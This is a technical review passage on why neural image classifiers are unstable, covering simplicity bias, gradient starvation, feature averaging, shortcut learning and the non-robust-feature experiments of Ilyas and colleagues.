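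The stable network in the proof does not use $x_2$ and adds up flat-topped bumps, as in the construction by Thesing and colleagues. It needs more units as the number of examples increases, and in the proof the number of units grows with the square of the number of examples.

This argument does not explain the earlier experiment with pairs of numbers, because 105 pieces are more than enough for its seven intervals. Something about the training must have led those networks to the cue.

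### How far the theorem reaches

The condition has a power of 3/2 because the narrow intervals are rare. A sample of $n$ points falls in only about $n^{2/3}$ different intervals, up to a constant, so reaching more intervals than a network has pieces takes a sample proportional to the number of pieces raised to the power 3/2. For one hidden layer of 104 units, the required sample size is about 1,076 times $C$. The constants chosen in the proof make $C$ roughly 4 million, which gives more than 4 billion examples.

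The theorem requires far more examples for deep networks. Ten hidden layers of 1,000 units each require about $10^{45}$ times $C$, while AlexNet was trained on 1.3 million photographs. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so smaller samples might also force a network to be inaccurate or unstable. The theorem does not prove that they do, however, and people who collect more data can use a larger network.

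A network that counts as "inaccurate" can also make few errors. A network with 104 units can follow the first 100 intervals using $x_1$ alone, ignoring the cue, and give one fixed answer for all the rest. Under the probabilities used in the proof, it would mislabel only about 5% of examples, because the later intervals turn up so rarely. Those intervals are also so narrow that even the correct label changes after a very small step in $x_1$. With $a = 1$, the 315th is only about 0.00001 wide.

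Most importantly, Bastounis and colleagues constructed the data to contain a perfect but fragile cue. The theorem does not imply that photographs contain such a cue. It also does not predict whether gradient descent would find the cue or produce a stable network that makes some errors.

*The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues, 2023) shows that network size is not always the obstacle to stability. Two networks of the same size can both label all the training and validation data correctly, even though one is stable and the other is unstable on nearly half of the data. Their weights can be almost identical. Training error is zero for both, so minimising it does not favour the stable network, and adding a penalty on large weights does not solve the problem.

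In the construction, the unstable network has a box-shaped region for one label, and the data points with that label sit exactly at the box's corners. In $n$ dimensions, a small random step from a corner stays inside the box with probability $1/2^n$, so when $n$ is large, almost any such step changes the label. The stable network's boundary is away from the data points.

Bastounis and colleagues also proved that a network that nearly minimises the training error can exist even though no algorithm can reliably compute it. For any algorithm, including one that makes random choices, there are training sets on which it fails with a probability as close to 1/2 as one likes. Failing here means that the computed outputs on the training examples differ from those of every such network by nearly 1/4 or more. The algorithm can read each coordinate to any finite number of digits, but never exactly.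 In the parity data, for example, a small network can fit the labels only if the cue is there, but however many digits the algorithm reads, a small enough cue looks the same as $x_2 = 0$. The theorem concerns the worst training sets, not typical ones. The pixels in an image file are whole numbers that a computer reads exactly, so this difficulty need not arise with photographs, although later calculations still involve rounding.

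### What training finds when a stable network is available

Other researchers have studied training itself, in settings simple enough to prove what kind of network it produces. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, considered $d$-dimensional data in $k$ clusters, each scattered around its own centre. Each cluster has one of two labels, and a label such as "vehicle" might cover separate clusters of cars, ships and lorries. The centres lie at distance $\sqrt d$ from the origin, in nearly perpendicular directions, so the clusters are far apart.

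The networks have one hidden layer of ReLU units and learn by gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. A stable solution exists, with one unit for each cluster and a negative constant that keeps the unit's output at zero for all other clusters. An input must move by more than $\sqrt d/8$ to change the label this network gives it.

By earlier theorems, once the training error is low enough, gradient flow moves the weights toward a solution that meets the basic mathematical conditions for having the smallest weights that still classify every training example correctly by a set margin. Frei and colleagues prove that every such network labels new examples correctly with high probability, but that a step of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ changes the label it gives to almost all of them. With many clusters, this step is much shorter than $\sqrt d$. The proof requires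 each label to cover a fair share of the clusters.

The result holds for any width, so adding units to the hidden layer does not remove the instability. In the theorem of Bastounis and colleagues, by contrast, a larger network can solve the problem. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) had earlier proved instability only on the training examples. Frei and colleagues extended that result to new examples and much larger training sets.

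Their proof leaves open which rule the trained network follows. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, proposed an answer. They rescale the data so that the $K$ cluster centres $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_K$ have length 1, and make them exactly perpendicular. Their conjecture is that the network adds up how strongly an example overlaps with all the centres of one label, and compares this with the sum for the other label:

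$$F(x) = \max\Big(0, \sum_{k \in +} \langle \mu_k, x\rangle\Big) - \max\Big(0, \sum_{k \in -} \langle \mu_k, x\rangle\Big).$$

This rule is fragile, as a short calculation shows. An example at the centre of a positive cluster has a score of 1. If its overlap with every positive centre falls by $t$ and its overlap with every negative centre rises by $t$, the score falls to $1 - Kt$, which reaches 0 at $t = 1/K$. This change has length $\sqrt K \times 1/K = 1/\sqrt K$.

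With 100 clusters, each overlap changes by 0.01 and the whole change has length 0.1. The altered example still has an overlap of 0.99 with its own centre and no more than 0.01 with any other. A rule that treats the centres separately can withstand a change of almost 0.71, which is half the distance between two centres.

The averaged rule is a false structure in the strict sense, because it is right on the training data and wrong on other examples nearby. But every centre in the sum does indicate its label, unlike an irrelevant cue such as the blue line on the fire trucks. The rule is fragile because it adds up many weak indications. An unstable network may therefore be using only genuine features. The averaged rule is also close to a linear one, which is consistent with simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find a simple rule before a more complex one.

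### Avoiding the averaged rule

Min and Vidal also looked for a way to make training find the separate centres. They replaced the ReLU with a unit whose output is raised to a power $p$ and then rescaled. For an input of length 1, this multiplies the usual output by $\cos^{p-1}\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the input and the unit's weights. The unit responds weakly to inputs that are not close to the direction of its weights, so training pulls it towards the nearest cluster centre instead of the average.

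Their stability theorem covers the two rules as written out by hand. They only conjectured that training finds these rules, and supported the conjecture with a partial analysis and simulations of 10 clusters in 1,000 dimensions. In the simulations, ordinary ReLU networks learned the averages, and networks with $p = 3$ learned the separate centres.

They then trained networks to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, treating each digit as a cluster. Higher powers again made the networks more stable, but the units did not learn individual digits. Stability also improved when the task was to name the digit, even though those labels have no known clusters within them. The theory that inspired the new unit doesn't seem to fully explain why it helps.

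*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proved a version of the conjecture about ordinary ReLU networks. Only the first layer is trained, and gradient descent comes close to the averaged rule after a finite number of steps. The proof requires the number of dimensions to grow at least as fast as the tenth power of the number of clusters, which for 10 clusters means 10 billion dimensions, up to a constant. Simulations with 10 clusters and only 3,072 dimensions also produced the averaged rule, so the requirement probably reflects the method of proof more than a real limit.

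More detailed labels can make a network more stable, even with the same type of unit. Li and colleagues prove that a network trained to identify the cluster, rather than just one of the two labels, learns the centres separately and is as stable as possible up to a constant factor. They tested this on CIFAR-10 by merging its ten classes into two groups of five. They trained one ResNet-18 on the two group labels and another on the ten original labels, then combined the second network's outputs into the same two groups. The network trained on ten labels was more robust to attacks, and the same was true when the two groups were odd and even digits.

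Detailed labels alone do not guarantee stability. Li and colleagues construct a network that fits all the cluster labels almost perfectly and is still unstable, but gradient descent does not find it. What a network learns in these settings therefore depends on the labels, the type of unit and the training method. This counts against the idea that training always makes a network learn an unstable rule.

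It is harder to say how much of the instability of ordinary image classifiers comes from averaging, because the classes in CIFAR-10 are not perpendicular clusters and real classifiers have many layers. Li and colleagues suspect that networks also combine many small, recognisable features within a class into one fragile feature. Their theorems do not cover this, but it would fit the suggestion that dogs' noses and cats' whiskers account for many non-robust features.

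### Instability from high dimension alone

Another explanation is that in a space with many dimensions, a small set of errors can lie close to almost every example, even without a false cue or a flaw in training. Suppose that examples follow a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 picture, and that a classifier is wrong on 1% of them, so the disagreement set $C$ has probability 0.01. However those errors are arranged, at least 99% of all examples lie within a distance of 4.7 from one. For comparison, two randomly chosen examples are typically about 78 apart.

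Photographs do not follow a normal distribution, and whether a stable classifier can exist depends on the distribution. Min and Vidal cite several proofs that none exists for certain distributions, and a result by Pal and colleagues that one can exist only if the data are concentrated in a small part of the space. Photographs probably meet that condition, since almost every random arrangement of pixels looks like static. High dimension does not rule out stability, because a stable network exists for the clusters of Frei and colleagues in any number of dimensions. Bastounis and colleagues similarly point out that people can recognise objects accurately without being misled by invisible changes.

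High dimension does offer a good explanation for why random noise rarely fools a classifier that is easy to attack on purpose. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) consider a picture close to a flat boundary between two labels. An attack can move the picture straight towards the boundary, but a random change is spread over all directions. In 3,072 dimensions, typically only about 1/55 of its length points towards or away from the boundary. The chance that a random change of a given length crosses the boundary falls exponentially with the number of dimensions.

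They tested this with networks that each distinguished two classes. For every picture they could attack successfully, they tried 2,000 random changes, up to 2, 5 or 10 times as long as the smallest successful attack they had found. The table gives median results for test pictures, and the last three rows show how many of the attackable pictures at least one random change could fool:

| | CIFAR-10 | Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | German traffic signs |
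|---|---|---|---|
| Open to attack | 89.96% | 53.01% | 77.00% |
| Fooled by noise, up to 2 times as long | 0.17% | 0.09% | 0.36% |
| Fooled by noise, up to 5 times as long | 2.57% | 13.35% | 5.1% |
| Fooled by noise, up to 10 times as long | 40.57% | 57.43% | 36.07% |

Large networks for ImageNet behaved in the same way. Attacks on a ResNet-50 succeeded on 94.2% of pictures, but random changes up to ten times as large fooled it on only 2.5% of those pictures. In the construction with data at the corners of a box, by contrast, almost any small random change alters the label. That construction proves that a network with low training error can be this unstable, but it is a poor model of how image classifiers fail.

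A single flat boundary does not fully explain the results either. On CIFAR-10, the best of 2,000 random changes, each ten times as long as the attack, would usually cover only about 60% of the distance to such a boundary, so noise of that size should almost never succeed. Yet it fooled the networks on about 41% of the pictures. Perhaps the real boundaries curve around the pictures, or lie closer in some directions than the attack revealed. Sutton and colleagues extend their theory to curved boundaries. They also find that adding random noise to the training pictures does little to prevent attacks and makes the networks considerably less accurate.

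Geometry can explain why a boundary is close and why noise seldom crosses it, but not why the network's boundary is in the wrong place. The network has still learned a false structure in the strict sense, though this structure need not involve any cue that a person could find in the pictures and name.

The universal perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found cannot settle which explanation is right. In the parity problem, one small change can mislead a network on many examples by removing a cue they share. In the cluster problem, a perturbation along a single direction, with its sign depending on the label, misleads every network that gradient flow can reach on nearly all examples, because these networks all combine the same genuine features. Sutton and colleagues prove, without assuming any particular cue, that an attack on one example is likely to work on others of the same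 class for a linear classifier in high dimension.

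## Why would training settle on the simpler pattern?

The third part of the conjecture is that training settles on false structures because they are simpler than the original structure and therefore easier to find. Thesing and colleagues accept that a network matching the original structure may also minimise the training error, but suggest that training may have trouble reaching it. Their explanation works only if training favours simple rules and the simple rules are the false ones. There is good evidence for the first condition, but the second is harder to test because researchers decide which rule is simple in most experiments.

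### How an easy cue starves a harder one

One mechanism comes from the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Classifiers usually use the logistic loss, or a version of it for many labels. With two labels, the network outputs a score whose sign gives the label. Let $m$ be the size of the score, counted as positive if the label is right and negative if it is wrong. The loss on one picture, and the strength of the signal that the picture sends to training, are

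$$\text{loss} = \log(1+e^{-m}), \qquad \text{signal} = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

The signal is 0.5 when $m = 0$, 0.12 when $m = 2$ and 0.0067 when $m = 5$. Pictures that the network already labels confidently therefore have almost no further influence on training.

Suppose 100 training pictures all contain a hard cue, such as an object's shape, and 90 of them also contain an easy one, such as a colour. At the start every score is 0, so the total signal for learning the shape is 50. Once the network has learned the colour well enough to bring those 90 pictures to $m = 5$, they contribute a total of only 0.6. The other ten still contribute 5, so the total is 5.6. If the network then memorises those ten pictures, the signal for learning the shape drops below 0.7.

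The hard cue does not simply catch up later. Take a linear model in which both cues always agree with the label, but the easy one has size 10 and the hard one size 1. Plain gradient descent from zero, with very small steps, gives these contributions of the hard cue to the score:

| | Easy cue present | Easy cue absent |
|---|---|---|
| When the total score with both cues reaches 5 | 0.05 | 0.63 |
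| After 100 times as much training | 0.10 | 4.99 |

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) analysed this effect for very wide networks in *Gradient Starvation*. They proved that when two features of unequal strength overlap in the training examples, strengthening the stronger one reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which described how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

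Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the effect with two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line just fitted between the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, the Adam method and several common ways of preventing overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

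Pezeshki and colleagues succeeded by replacing the common penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs. The combined loss is then lowest when $m$ has the same moderate value for every picture. An easy cue can no longer reduce the loss by making the network ever more confident on some pictures without improving its outputs on the rest.

They tested this on coloured handwritten digits, where the task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9. Colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of the training pictures but only 10% of the test pictures. Standard training scored 23.7% on the test, and training with the new penalty scored 68.4%. The best possible score was 75%, because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong. They also tested it on photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognise blond hair and very few of the blond people were men. The penalty raised accuracy on blond men from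 40% to 83% but lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%.

The penalised network still used colour. On blank pictures that contained only the misleading colour, it scored 9.4%, the same as the standard network, but it was less confident, so the shape could outweigh the colour when both were present. The result shows that training can reach a better rule. However, Pezeshki and colleagues chose the penalty's strength using the test conditions of the coloured digits, and someone who did not know about the colour might not have found the right setting.

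### Digits joined to photographs

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives a clear demonstration of simplicity bias. The experiment used pictures with a handwritten digit in the top half and a CIFAR-10 photograph in the bottom half. One class paired the digit 0 with photographs of cars, and the other paired the digit 1 with photographs of trucks. Either half was enough to identify the class. The network GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone.

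They trained four kinds of network on 50,000 joined pictures, and all four reached about 100%. They then randomised one half at a time by replacing it with the same half of a randomly chosen picture, so that it no longer carried any information about the label. The table gives their results as AUC, a score that is 1 if the network's outputs separate the classes perfectly and about 0.5 if it is guessing:

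| Network | Intact pictures | Photograph randomised | Digit randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| GoogLeNet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| ResNet50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| DenseNet121 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |

The networks ignored the photographs completely. Shah and colleagues report that three of them were 99.9% to 100% accurate on intact pictures and 49% to 50% accurate after randomisation. They label the second set of figures as results for randomised photographs, but this contradicts their text and their other results, so the figures almost certainly belong to randomised digits.

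The photographs alone gave only about 95% accuracy, but Shah and colleagues ruled out the digits' greater reliability as the reason the networks preferred them. They used artificial data in which each example consisted of 50 numbers. The first number gave the label through a single threshold. Each of the other 49 gave it through seven alternating intervals, much like the parity rule. All 50 cues were perfectly reliable, yet the networks used only the first. When that cue was missing, the same kinds of network learned the alternating cues and scored about 100%.

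The networks used only the simple cue even when its accuracy was limited to at most 95% and any one of the other 49 cues would have given 100%. They scored between 94.0% and 94.9%, and these were the best results from 180 combinations of training settings. Gradient starvation doesn't fully explain this, because examples that the simple cue cannot classify still produce a strong training signal. But accuracy on the training set was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so the networks probably memorised many of those examples instead of learning an alternating cue.

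Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such demonstrations use partly artificial data because there is no general, rigorous definition of a feature. They supply a definition for networks with one hidden layer. It is still hard to list the cues available in ordinary photographs and rank them by simplicity.

### Reliable cues and available cues

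Training can favor a cue because it predicts the label well or because the network can extract it easily. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call these properties predictivity and availability in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, where they varied the two separately. Each of their artificial examples contained two hidden numbers, a core number and a shortcut number. The sign of the core number matched the label 90% of the time, and the sign of the shortcut number matched it no more often. They multiplied each number by its own factor before adding it to the input, so the number with the larger factor was easier to extract.

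The best possible rule's predictions don't depend on these factors, because rescaling a number doesn't change how much information it carries about the label. If the shortcut is right 85% of the time, the best rule gives it about 0.4 times the weight of the core cue and scores 90.7%, hardly better than the core cue alone. When Hermann and colleagues made the shortcut 64 times larger than the core cue in this situation, ReLU networks relied on it more than the best rule does, and the excess grew with the number of layers. They conclude that enough availability can make a network rely on a less predictive cue over a more predictive one. But their measure compares each network with the best rule, so a positive value doesn't by itself mean that the network gives the shortcut more weight than the core cue.

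The result was similar for pictures. Each picture contained a circle and a square, and the colour of either shape indicated the label. A ResNet-18 was biased towards the circle when the circle covered four times the area of the square, even if the circle's colour was the less reliable cue.

Hermann and colleagues also derived which of two cues a very wide ReLU network is more sensitive to. It is the cue with the larger product $a\mu$, where $a$ is the cue's availability and $\mu$ is a value that rises with its predictivity. A cue that is right 90% of the time has $\mu = 1.28$, and one that is right 85% of the time has $\mu = 1.04$, so the network is more sensitive to the second if it is more than 1.24 times as available. A cue that is right only 60% of the time would have to be about five times as available as the 90% cue. These thresholds are rough, because the proof assumes very little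 variation within each class and approximates how the network learns. The result also predicts which cue the network prefers but doesn't usefully estimate how strongly.

Hermann and colleagues proved that linear networks have no such preference. This seems to conflict with the linear example above, where the larger cue dominated, but both cues in that example were always right. In their data the classes overlap, so examples on which the shortcut is wrong continue to have a strong effect on training until the weights approach the best rule.

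Availability and predictivity are not entirely independent. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured a shortcut's availability from the training data and found that it increased with the shortcut's correlation with the correct label. Researchers can fix the size of a circle in advance, but an availability score computed from labelled data partly reflects predictivity.

### Three meanings of "simple"

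Shah and colleagues measure simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces that a boundary needs in order to classify as well as possible with a given cue. For Hermann and colleagues, what matters is how large a cue is in the input and how much processing a network needs to recover it. Thesing and colleagues add the number of training examples required. The first two measures can disagree:

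| Experiment | Fewer pieces | Larger in the input | Favoured by training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and alternating intervals | threshold | neither | threshold |
| Colours of a circle and a square | neither | circle | circle |
| Pairs of numbers with a planted cue | planted cue | number that sets the parity | planted cue |

The number of pieces cannot explain the preference for the larger circle, and size predicts the wrong result for the pairs of numbers, where the planted cue was only 0.0001. The Adam optimizer may have cancelled the disadvantage of being so small. If so, how easily a cue is learned depends on the training method as well as the cue.

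Measuring a rule's simplicity by the number of examples needed to learn it fits the result for pairs of numbers, where seven examples were enough for the cue rule. But this measure also depends on how the learner works, and it comes close to defining simple rules as the ones training finds, which would make "training finds simple rules" true by definition. To avoid this, researchers have to choose the measure before they train the network, as Shah and colleagues did with the number of pieces and Hermann and colleagues did with the size of the shapes.

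### Simple rules can be stable

The conjecture is that false structures are simple and unstable, but neither property implies the other. The pixel-sum rule from the stripes experiment is fragile only because the brightness cue was so faint. If the cue were 0.2 per pixel instead of 0.01, the rule would be just as simple and still false, but it would withstand every change smaller than 0.2. A complicated rule can also be fragile, as the parity rule is where its intervals become very narrow.

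Shah and colleagues suggest a looser link. A network that uses a single cue is easier to fool than one that combines many, because an attacker doesn't have to change many cues at once. In the joined pictures, 99.3% of the strength of the universal perturbation they computed for DenseNet121 was in the digit half.

Their results for adversarial training show that a network can rely on a simple cue without being fragile. They attacked the networks by changing each pixel value by up to 0.3. Accuracy under attack was at most 0.1% after standard training and between 98.1% and 99.1% after adversarial training. They report that the adversarially trained networks still used the digit and ignored the vehicle photographs.

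### Classifiers that model the whole picture

An ordinary classifier learns how probable each label is for a given picture, so it can stop learning once a few cues settle the label. A generative classifier learns how probable each picture is for a given label, then chooses the label that makes the picture most probable. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) built such classifiers from diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. To classify a picture, they add noise, have the model predict that noise under each possible label, and choose the label with the smallest error. Because the model has to account for the whole picture, it cannot meet its training objective by learning only an easy cue.

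The table compares this method with standard training. The "hard test" for Waterbirds and CelebA (celebrity photographs) is the group with the lowest accuracy. For Camelyon (tissue slides), it is a hospital that was absent from training. For FMoW (satellite pictures), it is the region with the lowest accuracy in a later period.

| Data set | Standard, ordinary test | Standard, hard test | Generative, ordinary test | Generative, hard test |
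|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 50.5% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 95.2% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 27.5% | 62.8% | 35.8% |

"Avoid" in the title is too strong, since the gap between the two tests is still about 22 percentage points for CelebA and 27 for FMoW. On CelebA, ordinary training with balanced classes did almost as well on the hard test, at 68.9%. But the improvement on Waterbirds is large, and Li, Kumar and Pathak chose their settings without using any knowledge of the shortcuts.

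They tested the explanation with text classifiers, where they could compare networks of the same size and design. The signal from examples that fitted the shortcut soon vanished in the ordinary classifier, as gradient starvation predicts, but did not fade in the generative one. Modelling the text without the label gave no benefit, so the generative classifier's advantage seems to come from modelling the input separately for each label.

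A generative classifier can still learn a false structure. In a simplified setting with a core cue, a shortcut and many noisy numbers, a linear generative method gave the shortcut almost no weight after as few as 16 examples, while a standard linear classifier needed thousands. When Li, Kumar and Pathak made the core cue four times as variable, the generative method did worse than the standard one on both ordinary and hard tests. The generative method appears to give the most weight to the most consistent cues. A blue line on every fire truck is perfectly consistent, so a generative classifier would probably use it too. Generative classifiers are also currently far too slow for most practical uses.

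### Does training force the outcome?

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, argue that whether a network learns the core cue or the shortcut depends on how many examples training uses for each adjustment. They treat every training example as a player with two strategies, pushing the network towards the core cue or towards the shortcut. A player's payoff is the reduction in its own loss. Strategies with higher payoffs spread, and players occasionally switch at random. Under their assumptions, all players end up with the shortcut strategy if each adjustment uses the whole training set, and with the core strategy if each adjustment uses a small random batch.

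The results depend heavily on the assumptions. Li, Gai and Zhang assume that the network already contains separate parts for the two cues, and they use squared error instead of the logistic loss. The theorem for small batches also assumes that universal use of the core strategy yields a higher reward than universal use of the shortcut. They acknowledge that this advantage can shrink in practice, and that a network that has learned much of the shortcut may be unable to recover.

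The experiment shows only a modest difference. On coloured digits whose colour matched the label 90% of the time, training on the whole set at once gave 97.10% test accuracy, and training in batches of 128 gave 98.06%. Even if all its mistakes were on the 10% of pictures with a misleading colour, the network trained on the whole set would have got about 71% of those right, so it was far from relying on colour alone.

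Other experiments show that small batches don't always prevent networks from learning shortcuts. Shah and colleagues tried batches of 4 to 256 examples, and their networks still relied entirely on the simple cue. The networks trained on pairs of numbers also learned the planted cue with batches of 50. Larger training steps normally make training noisier, and the game-theoretic account predicts that such noise should reduce the use of shortcuts, but Suhail and Sethi found that larger steps increased the use of planted squares.

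The conjecture is wrong if "forces" means that the data allow only one rule, because changing the penalty or the training objective can produce a different rule from the same pictures. The starting point matters too. Shah and colleagues took a network that already used the alternating cues and trained it on data that also contained the simple cue. The network came to rely on the simple cue as well, but still depended partly on the alternating cues.

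Thesing and colleagues limit their claim to current training, so these alternatives do not directly refute it. But standard training does not always make a network rely entirely on the simpler pattern either. When a planted digit did not match the object in a few pictures, the networks Tsoy and Konstantinov tested still used the object to some extent. The evidence supports a strong tendency toward the simpler pattern, though the tendency varies with the data, the network and the loss.

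A preference for simple cues does not always lead to a false structure. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that gradient starvation can protect a network from overfitting if the dominant cue works on new pictures, because it keeps the network from learning weaker patterns that may be accidental. Whether the preference does harm depends on which cues are easy to extract from real photographs and whether those cues are part of what the label means.

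## Do photographs contain predictive patterns that people cannot see?

Researchers can look for visible cues by inspecting the pictures, but they need another method for cues that people cannot see. To test for these, Ilyas and colleagues faintly altered photographs so that a network misclassified them, relabelled the altered pictures with the network's wrong answers, and trained a second network on them. The second network correctly classified many ordinary photographs, and researchers still disagree about why it could do so.

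### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture $x$ into a number, such as a score for how furry the picture looks. They scale every feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that for some $\rho > 0$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,f(x)\,\big] \geq \rho.$$

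Let $\Delta$ be the set of changes that count as small. A feature is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change in this set, so that for some $\gamma > 0$

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma.$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second for every $\gamma \geq 0$.

The brightness cue in the stripes experiment is an example. Let $y = +1$ for vertical stripes, and let $f(x)$ be the pixel sum minus 96, divided by 10.24. This feature equals $y$ on every training picture, so its usefulness is 1. Changing each of the 1,024 pixels by up to $\epsilon$ moves $f$ by up to $100\epsilon$, which leaves a robust usefulness of $1 - 100\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.02$, robust usefulness is $-1$, and the feature has the wrong sign on every picture. With $\epsilon = 0.005$, it is still 0.5. Whether a feature is robust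 therefore depends on which changes count as small.

Even the most accurate classifier may have to rely on non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues analyse two classes that form bell-shaped clouds around opposite centres, where the most accurate classifier gives most weight to measurements that vary little within a class. Suppose one measurement averages $+1$ in one class and $-1$ in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. A second, independent measurement averages $+0.05$ or $-0.05$, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The first measurement alone gives 84% accuracy, the second 99.4%, and both together 99.6%. The most accurate classifier gives the second measurement 125 times as much weight, so changing that measurement by 0.06 reverses the predicted label of a typical example. The classifier is unstable even though the pattern it relies on is real. Ilyas and colleagues also describe data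 for which a perfectly accurate and stable rule exists, but standard training finds an unstable one.

### Pictures rebuilt from a network's features

Nobody can list all the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to select them. The layer just before a network's output computes a list of numbers, and the output is a weighted sum of these numbers. To keep only the features that a stable network uses, they trained a ResNet-50 adversarially on CIFAR-10. Then, for each training picture, say of a dog, they chose a second training picture at random and altered it until the stable network computed nearly the same numbers for it as for the dog. They labelled the altered picture "dog". Any feature that the network ignores should stay as it was in the random picture, where it has nothing to do with dogs.

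They made a comparison set the same way, using a network with standard training. The table shows how well different networks labelled the ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures, with and without attacks. An attack's size is its length in the space of 3,072 pixel values, each between 0 and 1. Spread evenly, an attack of size 0.5 changes each value by about 0.009, or roughly 2 of the usual 255 brightness steps.

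| Training method and pictures | No attack | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, rebuilt with the stable network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, rebuilt with the unstable network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Standard training produced a much more stable network when the training pictures had been rebuilt using a network that was already stable. This is evidence that instability comes partly from the data, and evidence against any claim that standard training leads to instability whatever the pictures contain.

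The gain disappears under stronger attacks. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 8 brightness steps. A network trained on the rebuilt pictures scored 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained one. When they used the new network to rebuild the pictures again, the results looked more like those from an unstable network. This suggests that non-robust features had come back, and that removing them from a training set is harder than the procedure allows for.

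### Pictures with the wrong label

The better-known experiment keeps the original photographs and adds perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues took a picture of a dog from CIFAR-10, perturbed it slightly until a standard network labelled it "frog", and stored it in a new training set under that label. To a person, it looks like a dog with the wrong label. In one version of the training set, they chose each new label at random. In the other, they shifted each label to the next class in CIFAR-10's fixed order, so every dog was labelled "frog" and every frog "horse".

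They trained new networks on these sets and tested them on untouched pictures with the true labels. Networks trained on the random labels reached 63.3% accuracy, and those trained on the shifted labels reached 43.7%. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gives 95.3%.

In the shifted version, all the pictures labelled "frog" show dogs, so a network that learned from what they visibly show would call dogs "frogs" and score 0% on the test. Only the faint perturbations connect these pictures with frogs. If the perturbations merely exploited an accidental flaw in the first network, ordinary pictures of frogs would have nothing in common with them, and learning them would not help on the test. The new network must therefore have learned something from the perturbations that also occurs in ordinary pictures of frogs.

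The experiment also tests which cues have more influence when they conflict. In an ordinary picture of a dog, what the new network has learned from visible cues points to "frog", while what it has learned from the perturbations points to "dog". The network gave the true label for 43.7% of the test pictures, the next label for 16.2%, and some other label for the remaining 40%. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, the new network gave the true label for 5.8% and the next label for 65.5%. Small perturbations can rarely add evidence for a new class to the features that an adversarially trained network uses, so the new network followed the visible cues more often.

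On a second data set, made from ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with shifted labels. These figures are harder to judge because the set has only nine broad classes, built from 203 ImageNet classes, and 118 of those 203 are dogs. Crawford and colleagues later repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments and got 62.0% and 33.4%, respectively.

Different network architectures also seem to learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on shifted pictures made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by perturbations made for the ResNet-50.

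### Leaked cues and copied mistakes

In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published a series of comments on these experiments. The original researchers replied jointly in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019).

One worry was that the perturbations might contain weak traces of visible cues. Suppose a visible feature is $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs. After random relabelling, it no longer correlates with the label. But if the perturbations raise it by 0.1 in pictures newly labelled "cat" and lower it by 0.1 in those newly labelled "dog", the correlation becomes 0.1. People would not notice the difference, but a network could use it to learn what cats look like.

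*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured this effect with ten features from a stable linear classifier. A new linear classifier, trained on only these features of the randomly relabelled pictures, scored 23.5% on the ordinary test. Goh compares this with 88%, but that is the accuracy on the ImageNet pictures, and the matching figure for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%. Leakage could therefore explain a substantial part of the result with random labels, especially since more complex features might leak more. With shifted labels, the same method scored only 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. The 43.7% accuracy with shifted labels is therefore stronger evidence than the 63.3% with random labels, even though it is lower. Engstrom and colleagues say they designed the shifted version partly to deal with leakage.

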